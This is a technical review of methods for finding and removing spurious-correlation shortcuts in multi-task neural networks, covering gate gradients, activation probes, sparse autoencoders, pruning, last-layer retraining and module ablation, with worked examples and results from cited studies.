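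The gradient of the core module, module 1, also changes a lot between the two datasets, although the module's relation to the label stays the same. Module 2 conflicts with it far more often on the held-out data, so the network is less certain and would gain more from extra weight on module 1. A difference in gradient between the datasets is therefore not enough to identify a shortcut. Absolute values would not distinguish the two modules, since both would score 0.157 in training and 0.462 on the held-out data.

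The example also shows why a module's training gradient can be zero even when the network relies heavily on that module. If the second gate weight could rise above 1 while the first stayed fixed, training would stop when the second reached about 1.57. At that point, the training gradient for module 2 would be zero, but its held-out gradient would be $+0.57$.

Another option for classification is the signed derivative of the correct label's score, $yz$, with respect to the gate weight, which equals $yc_i$. For module 1 it averages 1 on both datasets, while for module 2 it averages 0.8 in training and −0.8 on the held-out data. The core module's average no longer changes between datasets because this derivative weights every case equally, whereas the loss gradient gives more weight to cases that are difficult for the network. The derivative of the score doesn't show how much the loss would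 change, but it is still a useful second test, since a core module should pass both.

### The children's film module in MovieLens

Hu and colleagues applied the procedure to the MovieLens film ratings. They treated each of the 18 genres as a task and split the data by time, so the held-out ratings came from a different period. The inputs included the words in each film's title. They trained a network with eight modules in the ordinary way, without the corrective method that the paper proposes.

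Hu and colleagues found that the task for children's films used module 5 in training, but that the module was harmful on the held-out data. To find out what the module responded to, they used Grad-CAM, a technique that uses gradients to highlight the parts of an input that matter most to a chosen part of a network. According to the paper's main text, the top words for module 5 included "strip" and "die", which have little to do with children's films. They suggest this may be because some children's films have "club" in the title, and "club" often occurs with "strip" and "die" in the titles of crime and war films.

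The word list in the appendix is less striking. It contains "good", "club", "young", "stripes" and "die", but not "strip", which is a different word from "stripes". "Young" could well be useful for predicting the ratings of children's films, in which case module 5 also carries some legitimate information.

In their slides, Hu and colleagues illustrate the explanation with four films: a children's film about a babysitters' club, "Strip tease" (comedy and crime), "All Strippers must die" (horror and crime) and "Hangmen also die" (drama and war). The explanation depends on "club" appearing with "strip" or "die", but among these titles "club" appears only in the children's one, without either word. Four titles are too few to rule the explanation out, but counting the words in all the titles would settle the matter quickly.

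The word list also has a simpler explanation. If the children's task trained module 5 to respond to "club" and the war task trained it to respond to "die", both words would appear on the list even if they never appeared in the same title. Grad-CAM shows what a module responds to, but not what the children's predictor uses from its output. A more direct test would be to delete "die" or "club" from the input and check whether the predicted ratings for children's films change.

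The held-out data raise two further problems. Ratings from different periods can involve different films, users and rating habits, so a change in the gradient may not come from a link between genres. The network may also have been trained on these data. In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues added the validation data to the ordinary network's training data, because their own method also had access to those labels. They don't state whether they did the same in the case study. If they did, the network had already fitted the data meant to expose its shortcuts, which would probably make module 5 look less harmful than it was.

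The case study is therefore reasonable grounds for suspecting module 5, but only weak evidence for the story about "club".

### Mixed modules in Multi-MNIST

The second case study is easier to judge because the correct answer is known: the left digit is spurious for the right-digit task, and vice versa. In the ordinary network, modules 3 and 4 attended to both digits. (After corrective training, each module focused on one side.)

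A mixed module of this kind could supply the wrong digit to either task, but the gradients alone might not reveal it. If we merge the two modules of the worked example into one that outputs $c_1 + c_2$, its gate gradient is the sum of theirs, which is −0.215 in training and −0.024 on the held-out data. The gradient stays negative because the core feature outweighs the spurious one, so the merged module passes the test even though it still contains the shortcut.

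This is why it helps to look at what the modules respond to as well as their gradients. But a module that responds to both digits does not prove a shortcut either, because the predictor for the right digit might not use the module's output about the left one. One could separate these cases by holding the other modules' outputs constant and taking the derivative of the right-digit score with respect to the left pixels. Any remaining sensitivity must pass through the module being tested. This method combines the spurious score with the module-level reading, and works whenever someone knows which part of the input is spurious.

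### An ambiguous formula

Hu and colleagues write the task-to-module gradient as

$$\frac{\partial\big(f(\Phi(x))[y]\big)}{\partial F}.$$

In the paper's spurious score, $F$ is a factor of the input, such as a pixel. In the case studies, $F$ has to refer to a module, but the paper does not specify whether this means the module's output or its gate weight. It is also unclear whether the case studies use absolute values, as the spurious score does. The notation $[y]$ selects the score of the correct label, which makes sense for digits, but a MovieLens task predicts a rating, so it has only one output and $[y]$ has nothing to select from.

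The conclusion depends on these details. With absolute values, a lower gradient on the held-out data would show only that the task reacts less to the module there, not that the module does harm. With signs but no loss, a positive derivative would mean that more of the module raises the predicted rating. This is an improvement for a film that the network underrates and a mistake for one that it overrates. For a rating $y$, a prediction $\hat{y}$ and a squared-error loss, the loss gradient takes this into account:

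$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_i} = 2(\hat{y} - y)\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial A_i}.$$

"Harmful on held-out data" has a clear meaning for this quantity. A study that uses the procedure should state what it differentiates, with respect to what, and whether it keeps the sign before averaging.

### Rescaling and saturation

Doubling a module's output and halving its gate weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but it doubles the gate gradients and halves the derivatives with respect to the module's output. The module can therefore move up a ranking based on gate gradients and down a ranking based on output derivatives.

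Multiplying the gate gradient by the gate weight solves this problem because the two changes cancel out. The product $A_{t,i}G_{t,i}$ is also the gradient we would get for Sun and colleagues' imaginary gate if we placed it after the real one. In the worked example, the gate weights are 1, so the numbers stay the same. Even without this correction, doubling or halving the gradient doesn't change its sign.

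Saturation is harder to deal with. When a network is very confident, small changes to its input barely affect its output, even when they alter features that it relies on. The derivative of the probability with respect to the logit is 0.105 at a logit of 2 and 0.000045 at a logit of 10. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) describes an image that a network classified as a reflex camera with probability 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients were mostly outside the camera. Removing part of the image raised the probability slightly, to 0.9966, and most of the high-gradient pixels were still outside the camera.

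Taking the derivative of the logit instead of the probability avoids saturation in the final layer, but gates can saturate too. Hu and colleagues keep each gate weight $A$ between 0 and 1 by passing a trainable number through a sigmoid, whose slope is $A(1-A)$. When $A$ is close to 1, the gradient with respect to the trainable number is close to zero even if the module matters a lot, so differentiating with respect to $A$ itself is better.

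Saturation inside the modules or the predictor calls for more than one gradient. Integrated gradients, a standard method in this area, averages the gradient over a series of steps between a baseline and the actual input. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) likewise computes gradients while parts of a network are under varying degrees of intervention, rather than only in the intact network. For a single gate, this means lowering the weight from its current value to 0 in small steps and averaging the gradients along the way. With the other gates fixed, the average times the gate weight equals the loss that the module saves or costs:

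$$A\cdot\overline{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}} = \mathcal{L}(A) - \mathcal{L}(0).$$

The correction can be large. In the worked example, based on the single gradient at the current setting, closing the gate of module 2 would raise the training loss by 0.057 and lower the held-out loss by 0.438. Closing it actually raises the training loss by 0.130 and lowers the held-out loss by 0.323. The single gradient gives the right direction for both changes but underestimates the rise in training loss by more than half.

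*How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) shows that skipping this averaging and simply multiplying a unit's activation by its gradient can give the wrong size or even the wrong sign for the unit's effect. For example, suppose a unit's output $u$ passes through the function $\max(u-1, 0)$. At $u = 1.1$ the final output is only 0.1, but activation times gradient gives 1.1. The paper instead proposes conductance, which measures the effect that passes through the unit as the input moves from the baseline to its actual value.

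### When a core module looks harmful

A positive gate gradient means that scaling a module down slightly would reduce the task's loss, but removing it entirely might not. An overconfident network can produce a positive gradient even for a useful core module.

Suppose a task has only one module, which is right in 99% of training cases. Training sets its contribution to the logit at about $+4.6$ or $-4.6$, which corresponds to 99% confidence, and the gate gradient on the training data is zero. The held-out images are blurrier, and the module is right in only 90% of them. The network is still 99% confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss and the gate gradient is $+0.41$. The procedure would flag the module as a shortcut, but closing the gate would raise the held-out loss from 0.47 to 0.69, the loss from guessing.

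Averaging the gradient as the gate closes completely reveals this error, because the average here is negative. The derivative of the correct label's score would also reveal it, because that derivative stays positive on both datasets. Without one of these checks, a drop in image quality can be mistaken for a spurious correlation.

### Comparing different kinds of tasks

A network for street scenes might both label pixels and estimate distances. The labeling loss is based on probabilities and the distance loss on errors in distance, so a gradient of 0.2 means something different for each task.

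The problem affects comparisons between tasks, not the search for a shortcut within one task. The units of depth do not affect whether the depth task's gradient for a module changes sign, so one could analyze each task separately. To show the tasks side by side, one could divide each task's gradients by their overall size, much as *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* does for the layers of a network.

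Dividing the gradient by the task's own average loss is another possibility, and gives the proportional change in the loss. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Hacking Task Confounder in Meta-Learning*, use a ratio of losses in a related setting, where a model learns from many tasks in order to adapt quickly to new ones. They trained a model on a target task, either directly or after first training it on another task, and divided the second loss by the first, as in

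$$\mathcal{R}_{i,j} = \frac{\text{loss on task } j \text{ after training on } i \text{ and then } j}{\text{loss on task } j \text{ after training on } j \text{ only}}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the other task did harm. In an experiment with 300 training tasks and 100 test tasks made from one image collection, some harmful pairs appeared throughout training, although transfer between tasks became more helpful overall. Ratios have no units, but they become unstable when the loss in the denominator is close to zero, which is common in networks that fit their training data perfectly. Held-out losses are therefore safer for a module-level comparison.

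### One split gives no error bars

Hu and colleagues report the spread of their accuracy results, but not of their module gradients. With 18 tasks and 8 modules, MovieLens has 144 task-module pairs to compare. Even if nothing had changed between the two periods, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about seven of them. The result for module 5 and children's films might be real or one of these false alarms.

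Small samples also make the sign unreliable. In the worked example, module 2's training gradient averages −0.057, while the values for individual cases have a standard deviation of 0.186. The standard error is about 0.019 with 100 cases, which makes the sign fairly certain, but it rises to 0.059 with ten cases, about as large as the average gradient. This matters most for rare groups, which are often the ones that reveal a shortcut.

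The simplest way to get error bars is to keep each example's gradient and recompute the averages on many random resamples of the data. For MovieLens, resampling whole films or users would be better, because ratings of the same film are not independent. It is also useful to repeat the procedure on two random halves of held-out data from the same period, because the differences between the halves show how much variation to expect when no correlation has changed.

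Resampling accounts only for variation from the choice of data. A second training run may divide the work between modules differently, so its module 5 may have nothing to do with module 5 in the first run. To repeat the analysis over several runs, one would first have to match the modules, for instance by how closely their outputs correlate on the same images or films. *Towards Calibrated Gradient-based Multi-Task Learning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that variance in the gradients makes multi-task training unstable and lowers performance. The same variance is a reason not to base a diagnosis on a few batches.

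### No direct test so far

No later study appears to have tested whether a sign change in these gradients correctly identifies a module that carries a shortcut. Building on Hu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues instead measure harm between whole tasks, and Wu and colleagues design their network with separate streams for core and other features.

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning* (Chai et al., 2025) looks for spurious links in the labels instead. Its method resamples the examples of each class and measures how much the correlation between two tasks' labels changes. This can identify which task is a likely source of shortcuts, but not which module carries them. The paper also points out that methods based on a shift between datasets can be sensitive to how the shift is constructed. This applies to the gradient comparison too, since a different held-out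 set could expose a different module.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) questions whether shortcuts are located in a single part of a network. It compares networks trained on skewed and clean data, layer by layer, and measures how much each layer contributes to the drop in accuracy on clean test data. The shortcuts were spread throughout the network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers by forgetting the core one. Those networks were not built from parallel modules, so the result may not apply to networks that are. But it suggests that gate gradients would miss the forgetting of core features, since they can only measure the value of what a module still outputs.

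A proper test seems feasible with MetaShift, one of the datasets that Chai and colleagues use, which has an animal task and a scene task. Cats and dogs are correlated with indoor and outdoor scenes in the training images but not in the test images. Both tasks are classification, so their gradients would be comparable. One could train a network with modules on these images and use the gradients to pick a suspect module. One could then check whether closing its gate for the animal task improves accuracy on the rare combinations of animal and scene more than closing any other gate does.

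## Reading shortcuts from activations

A module's activations show what it represents, whether or not any task uses that information, so they can reveal a mix of core and spurious features that gradients can miss. To read them, we need examples labeled for the suspected feature.

For a network with several modules and tasks, the procedure is:

1. Choose a suspected feature, such as a water background, and label a small set of held-out examples for its presence.
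2. Run these examples through the trained network and record each module's output.
3. Score each module, either by correlating the label with the activation of each unit (each number in the output) or by training a linear probe on the whole module.
4. Compare how much each task's output depends on the part of the module that carries the feature.

For the correlation, let $s_j$ be 1 if example $j$ has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let $h_j$ be the unit's activation. The Pearson correlation is

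$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j (s_j-\bar{s})(h_j-\bar{h})}{\sqrt{\sum_j (s_j-\bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (h_j-\bar{h})^2}},$$

where the bars denote averages. It runs from −1 to 1. A linear probe instead fits a weighted sum of all the units to the label, and its accuracy on fresh examples is the module's score. A probe can detect a feature that many units each carry weakly. However, with more units than examples it can fit almost any labels, so accuracy on the examples used to fit it means little.

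Step 4 is necessary because all tasks receive the same module outputs, so step 3 gives each module a single score that applies to every task. One way to bring the tasks in is to average the module's output over the examples with the feature, subtract the average over those without it, and combine the difference with the gradient of the task's score $z_t$:

$$\Delta_{t,i} = \left\langle \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial \Phi_i},\; \bar{\Phi}_i^{\text{with}} - \bar{\Phi}_i^{\text{without}} \right\rangle.$$

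This estimates how much the feature changes task $t$'s score through module $i$. Suppose a water background raises the background module's only output by 2, and each task's score is a sum of the modules' outputs, weighted by that task's gate weights. If the background module's gate weights are 0.4 for the animal task and 0.9 for the scene task, the feature raises the two scores by 0.8 and 1.8. Only the scene task should respond to the background. Rescaling a module's output and adjusting its gate weights to compensate changes the gradients but not this estimate.

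### Correlations in the labeled examples

The choice of examples in step 1 can produce false alarms. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for every waterbird and 0 for every landbird, whatever the background. In the Waterbirds training set, this unit's correlation with water backgrounds is 0.87, because most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land. In a set with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background, the correlation is zero.

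The labeled set should therefore be balanced across the groups. If one group is unavailable, the examples can come from a single class instead. Among waterbirds alone, the unit's output never changes, so it can't vary with the background.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a classifier on skin images that never contained the outline of a microscope lens. They then inserted this artifact into the images used for the analysis, varying its correlation with melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance that linear probes assigned to the artifact rose with this correlation, up to 12% of the total across 18 concepts, even though the network was the same throughout and could not have learned the artifact as a shortcut.

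Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each feature explains after accounting for the other features and the label. When two features explain the same variation, ICON attributes it to the one with the stronger link to the activations. By this measure, the artifact explained less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers of the clean network. Across ten networks trained with the artifact in 0 to 90% of melanoma images, its share in the output rose from about zero to 43%.

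The early layers encoded the artifact in both the clean network and a network trained with the artifact. The clean network filtered it out in its last few layers, while the other network carried it through to the output. Parallel modules don't form a sequence like this, but one could compare them with the later layers of each task's predictor.

ICON is far from exact. In simulations with known answers, its error at two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. It can only consider the features it is given, and it can underrate the weaker of two correlated features even when the network uses both. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with other tests. For example, ICON's results suggested that a brain-scan classifier for binge drinking relied mainly on the person's sex. When they retrained the classifier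 on data where sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to guessing.

### Muting units of a sparse autoencoder

Many units respond to several features at once, so switching one off may remove a core feature along with a spurious one. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these features. It rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them close to zero, and reconstructs the original activations from that list. Ideally, each number tracks one feature.

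Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to the penultimate layer, the last one before the classifier. Their autoencoder minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{H}|h_{ij}|,$$

where $x_i$ are the layer's activations for image $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction and $h_{ij}$ is the activation of the autoencoder's unit $j$. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most units toward zero, and $\lambda = 0.7$ sets its strength.

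They ranked the autoencoder's units by their Pearson correlation with the shortcut feature and set the top 1% to zero. They then reconstructed the activations and passed them to the original classifier without changing its weights.

Their two datasets were Waterbirds and a version of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) images, some of which contain colored patches. In this version, about half the benign images have a patch, but only 0.5% of the malignant ones do. The worst group is malignant lesions with a patch, which a network relying on the patch would classify as benign.

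The comparison methods were last-layer retraining, which fits a new classifier on the existing activations, and subsampling, which trains on equal numbers of examples from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with the result for the better comparison method in each case.

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Muting, 25 labels per group | Best rival, 25 labels | Muting, 200 labels | Best rival, 200 labels |
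|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC | 33.5 | 74.9 | 27.7 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.5 |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 72.1 |

With ResNet50, muting worked well even with few labels, and more labels hardly helped. This makes sense if a few units clearly encode the shortcut, since a small sample is enough to find them. The two other methods also have to fit weights, and with 25 labels per group, both did worse on ISIC than the uncorrected network.

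Muting was much less effective with AlexNet, an older network. On Waterbirds, the other two methods beat it at every number of labels, and on ISIC they overtook it at 100 labels per group. AlexNet may mix the background and the bird in ways that the autoencoder can't separate, though the paper doesn't test this. Small differences in the table mean little, because with only 100 test images per group, a worst-group accuracy near 75% has a standard error of about 4 points.

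Ahsan and colleagues also tried labeling just 50 images, all from one class. With ResNet50, worst-group accuracy was still 74.3% on ISIC and 81.8% on Waterbirds. One class can be enough because holding the class fixed separates the shortcut from the label.

They also varied the share of units they muted in ResNet50 on Waterbirds. Accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed flat until more than 70% of the units were muted. According to the paper, this shows a stable separation between shortcut and core features. It at least shows that the percentage needs little tuning.

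The sharp rise suggests that a few units account for most of the shortcut's effect, so the result doesn't mean that 70% of the units encode the background. The classifier may not need most of the others, because they are rarely active or duplicate information elsewhere. Muting randomly chosen units would help tell these explanations apart, but the paper reports no such control. If accuracy again stayed flat, the plateau would reflect redundancy rather than a good ranking.

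Higher accuracy also does not show that the background information is gone. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate (2025)* tested a related method on embeddings of face images, replacing the 100 of 512 dimensions most strongly linked to race, gender or age. A linear probe could still predict each attribute with less than a 1% loss in performance.

Autoencoders can mix correlated features, which is a particular weakness when reading shortcuts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that this happens when an autoencoder has too few units. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found a similar problem when too few units can be active at once. Its toy example had five features, with two active on average. An autoencoder that allowed two active units recovered every feature correctly. When it allowed only 1.8 on average, the units for four of the features each absorbed part of the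 fifth, which was correlated with them.

Ahsan and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the training data, in which core and spurious features are correlated, so a unit for waterbirds could also partly encode water. The Spurious Correlation Removal benchmark, which *Aligned Training (2026)* describes, tests for such mixing. One version trains a classifier to predict people's professions from an autoencoder's units, using data in which profession correlates with gender. It then switches off the gender units and measures accuracy on balanced data. If those units also encode profession, switching them off makes the profession predictions worse.

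It is also unclear how much an autoencoder adds. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could identify spurious correlations in language models about as well. But *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) found that the model's own neurons mixed several features, while some autoencoder units responded specifically to land or water backgrounds. Suppressing such units worked best in the middle layers, so the penultimate layer may not be the best place to intervene.

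Ahsan and colleagues argue that muting the network's original neurons would ruin its performance, but they don't report trying it.

### Scoring neurons by their heatmaps

In their 2025 study, Le and colleagues did switch off original neurons, and average accuracy did not collapse. To choose the neurons, they used Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the image regions that each neuron responded to. They then calculated the share of the heatmap that fell on the spurious region, which they call the neuron spurious score, or s-score:

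$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}.$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is neuron $i$'s heatmap for image $j$, with each pixel set to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. The mask $m_j$ is 1 on the spurious region and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel, and the inner sums run over the pixels. If a heatmap covers 40 pixels and 30 of them lie on the colored patch, the score for that image is 0.75.

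Their ISIC training set had 6,314 benign images without a patch and 5,526 with one. It also had 1,571 malignant images, none with a patch, so they inserted patches into malignant images to test that missing group.

In a ResNet18, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8 over 50 training images. Heatmaps of high-scoring neurons consistently covered the patch, and those of low-scoring neurons covered the lesion. Neurons with intermediate scores had heatmaps that covered the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Le and colleagues (2023) show one such neuron, whose heatmap covers the lesion when there is no patch and moves to the patch when there is one.

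The 2025 study then compared several ways to reduce the network's reliance on the patch. The worst group was again malignant lesions with a patch.

| Change to the ResNet18 | Worst-group accuracy | Average s-score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Prune neurons with scores above 0.7 | 0.40 | not reported |
| Fine-tune the last layer on balanced groups | 0.51 | not reported |
| Prune those neurons, then fine-tune | 0.56 | not reported |
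| Retrain the last layer by logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Learn which weights to prune throughout the network | 0.73 | 0.18 |

Pruning the neurons that most clearly encoded the patch raised worst-group accuracy by only 3 points, so most of the shortcut must have depended on other neurons, probably the mixed ones. Muting 1% of the autoencoder's units had a much larger effect in Ahsan and colleagues' experiment. The autoencoder may have separated the patch from the lesion more cleanly, or correlation may be a better way to choose units than heatmaps. The networks and test sets also differed, so we can't tell from these two results which explanation is right.

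The s-score shows where a neuron responds but not what it responds to. Le and colleagues give an example of a neuron that seems to respond to the edge of the patch but gets a low score because its heatmap hardly overlaps with the patch. The score also requires a feature with a definite location. *Salient ImageNet (2021)*, which asked crowd workers to judge from heatmaps whether units were core or spurious, warns that this approach may fail for features such as gender.

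A low score doesn't mean that a network ignores the patch. The average score in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, was only 0.23 on ISIC and 0.14 on Waterbirds, but the network's worst-group accuracy on ISIC was 0.16, lower than that of any convolutional network in the study.

Le and colleagues attribute the low scores to heatmaps that spread over the whole image. This could explain the result on ISIC, where the patch is small. It is less convincing for Waterbirds, where the background usually fills most of the image and a diffuse heatmap should score high. Empty heatmaps, which count as zero, may have lowered the average, or Grad-CAM may work poorly on these networks.

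Whether transformers learn the shortcut also seems to depend on the model and its training. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity (2026)* reports that three pretrained models, DinoV2, ViT and SigLIP, did not seem to pick up the Waterbirds correlation. Le and colleagues' fine-tuned ViT-B/16 did pick it up, with a worst-group accuracy of 0.65.

### Retraining the last layer

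Kirichenko and colleagues introduced last-layer retraining, or deep feature reweighting. It keeps the earlier layers and replaces the last with a new logistic regression, fitted to the activations on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. In Le and colleagues' ResNet18, this set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero and nearly doubled worst-group accuracy on ISIC, although average accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.79.

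The average s-score hardly changed. Retraining the last layer doesn't alter the neurons themselves, so they still represented the patch. Even the neurons that kept their weights apparently responded to the patch about as much as before.

A small example shows how such a network can still stop relying on the patch. Let $c$ be a core feature and $s$ a spurious one, and suppose two neurons output

$$n_1 = c+s, \qquad n_2 = c-s.$$

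A classifier that uses only $n_1$ depends on the spurious feature, but one that adds the two neurons gets $2c$, which doesn't depend on that feature even though both neurons still encode it. The average s-score is the same for both classifiers because it doesn't take into account how the last layer combines the neurons.

Last-layer retraining shows whether the core feature is available. In a network with several tasks, one could freeze the modules and refit only the animal task's predictor on balanced groups. If worst-group accuracy rises, the modules already carried enough information about the animals, and the old predictor used it badly. This would not affect the scene task.

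In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the size of the small groups from 5% to 100% of the large ones, in both the training and retraining data. Retraining the last layer brought clear gains only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. A failure on unbalanced data is therefore weak evidence about what the modules represent.

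Better worst-group accuracy doesn't prove that the output ignores the spurious feature, either. The 2023 study by Le and colleagues reports these accuracies on ISIC, in percent:

| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

After retraining, the network did much better on patched images of both classes. If it had simply used the patch as a sign of a benign lesion, it should have done worse on malignant lesions with a patch. The patches on malignant images were pasted in, and the new last layer, retrained using 60 such images, may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. The correction would then have created a new shortcut, which would raise test accuracy because the malignant test images also have pasted patches.

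Correcting a shortcut can also reverse it. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) replaced the last layer with one that uses only a few units per class, so that people could inspect those units. They applied this to a toxic comment classifier that its developers had trained not to associate words for religions and other identities with toxicity. The classifier instead associated these words with non-toxic comments. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the prediction to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases with the sparse layer and 62.2% with the original layer.

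### Pruning the earlier layers

The last method in Le and colleagues' comparison, PruSC, learns which weights to remove throughout the network without changing the rest. It removed 65% of the weights in the last layer and 48% of those in the whole network. Its worst-group accuracy of 0.73 was close to the 0.71 from last-layer retraining, but the average s-score fell by more than half. Two networks can therefore have similar worst-group accuracy even when one represents the patch much more strongly.

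Le and colleagues also tried to isolate the part of the network that encodes the patch. They froze the trained weights and learned which ones to keep, using training data that excluded benign images with patches. Within each class, the pruned network's accuracy was nearly the same with and without a patch, so the patch had lost most of its influence. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose from 37% to about 45%.

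However, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. Le and colleagues say the removed connections also carried information needed to recognize malignant lesions. If so, cutting those connections could not remove the model's reliance on the patch without also making it worse at recognizing these lesions.

The drop may have a simpler cause. Only benign images had patches in training, so the absence of a patch was evidence of malignancy. About 12% of all training images were malignant, compared with 20% of those without a patch. A network that can no longer detect patches loses this evidence and should classify fewer patch-free lesions as malignant, even if the removed connections encoded only the patch. Removing a shortcut can therefore lower accuracy on a group that benefited from it, so such a drop does not by itself show that a component mixes core and spurious features.

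### What a probe reads and what the output uses

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to judge factual statements under an instruction to answer incorrectly. A linear probe on one layer classified the statements as true or false, and a sparse autoencoder split the same layer into 16,384 features. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "true" and "false" was to them, as measured by gradients.

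Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance alone would give less than one, so the rankings are weakly related. Averaged over five runs, removing features that ranked high on both lists changed 10.5% of the model's answers. Removing the same number that ranked high only for the probe changed 5.9%, and removing random features changed 1.0%. On held-out statements, the figures were 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. Features that ranked high only for the probe therefore affected the answers, but less than those that also ranked high by gradient.

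Much of the weakness came from ranking features by the probe's weights alone, which ignores how active each feature is. Removing a feature that aligns closely with the probe changes little if the feature rarely activates. When Tiwari and colleagues also took activation into account, removing 16 features changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 that aligned best with the probe. For the same reason, the estimate $\Delta_{t,i}$ in step 4 uses the actual change in a module's output rather than a probe's weights.

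## Switching modules off and retraining them

Gradients and correlations can identify a module that probably carries a shortcut, but a gradient only estimates the effect of a small change, and a correlation can pick out information that no task uses. An intervention tests the module's role directly by changing only that module and measuring how the predictions respond. Ablation, which means switching the module off, tests whether the trained network depends on it. Retraining the module on different data tests how its training contributed to the shortcut.

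### The ablation procedure

For a network with several modules and tasks, the procedure is:

1. Collect held-out examples labeled by group, with enough examples from the rare groups.
2. Measure the loss and accuracy of every task on every group.
3. Replace one module's output with a constant, either zero or the module's average output, and measure again.
4. Restore the module and do the same for each of the others.
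5. Compare the suspect with modules of similar size, meaning those that contribute about as much to the task's weighted sum.

Setting a module's output to zero is the same as closing all its gates. Each task's predictor uses only that task's own gates, so one run gives the result for every task. (If the gates use a softmax, one also has to decide whether to rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one.)

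If the module encodes backgrounds, switching it off should reduce performance on the scene task in every group. If the network also uses the module as a shortcut for the animal task, performance on that task should fall where animal and background match and rise where they don't.

The earlier example, in which module 1 encodes the core feature and module 2 encodes the spurious one, shows the same pattern. The table gives the average loss for each version of the network.

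| | Training | Held-out | Cases where the modules agree | Cases where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both modules on | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Module 2 off | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Module 1 off | 0.41 | 1.21 | 0.31 | 1.31 |

Switching off the spurious module raises the training loss but halves the held-out loss, while switching off the core module raises both. A useful module and a spurious one can therefore be hard to tell apart using the training loss alone.

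The last two columns do not depend on how often the modules agree, so with group labels the pattern is visible even in data where the spurious correlation is as strong as in training. Without group labels, the pattern is visible only if the correlation in the held-out data is weak enough. In this example, switching off module 2 lowers the average loss only if the spurious feature matches the label in fewer than about 67% of cases.

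Accuracy on every group also matters, not just on the worst one. Removing a module that pushes every prediction toward "landbird" will help with waterbirds on land, usually the worst group in Waterbirds, but it will also make the network worse at recognizing landbirds on water. Removing a background shortcut should help with both groups.

The comparison in step 5 rules out the possibility that removing almost anything would have helped. De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, using images of digits whose background color was a shortcut. They removed equal shares of a network's filters, chosen in three ways. When they chose filters at random, accuracy on unbiased test images fell quickly. When they chose by the size of the weights, accuracy fell more slowly but never rose above that of the full network. Accuracy rose only when they chose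 filters by searching for less biased subnetworks, and only when the share removed was within a certain range.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zero is the simplest replacement, but the rest of the network may never have received a zero from that module. Suppose module 2 outputs 4 or 6 instead of −1 or +1, and the predictor subtracts 5 to compensate. The intact network behaves as before. Setting module 2's output to zero shifts every logit down by 5, so the network predicts −1 for everything and its loss rises to 2.01 on both datasets, which would make the spurious module look essential. Replacing the output with its average, 5, gives the correct loss of 0.31.

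*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an output with its average removes only the information that varies between examples, while setting it to zero also removes whatever is constant. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that, as a result, the researchers had to keep more of a language model to maintain good performance when they set the unwanted parts to zero instead of their averages.

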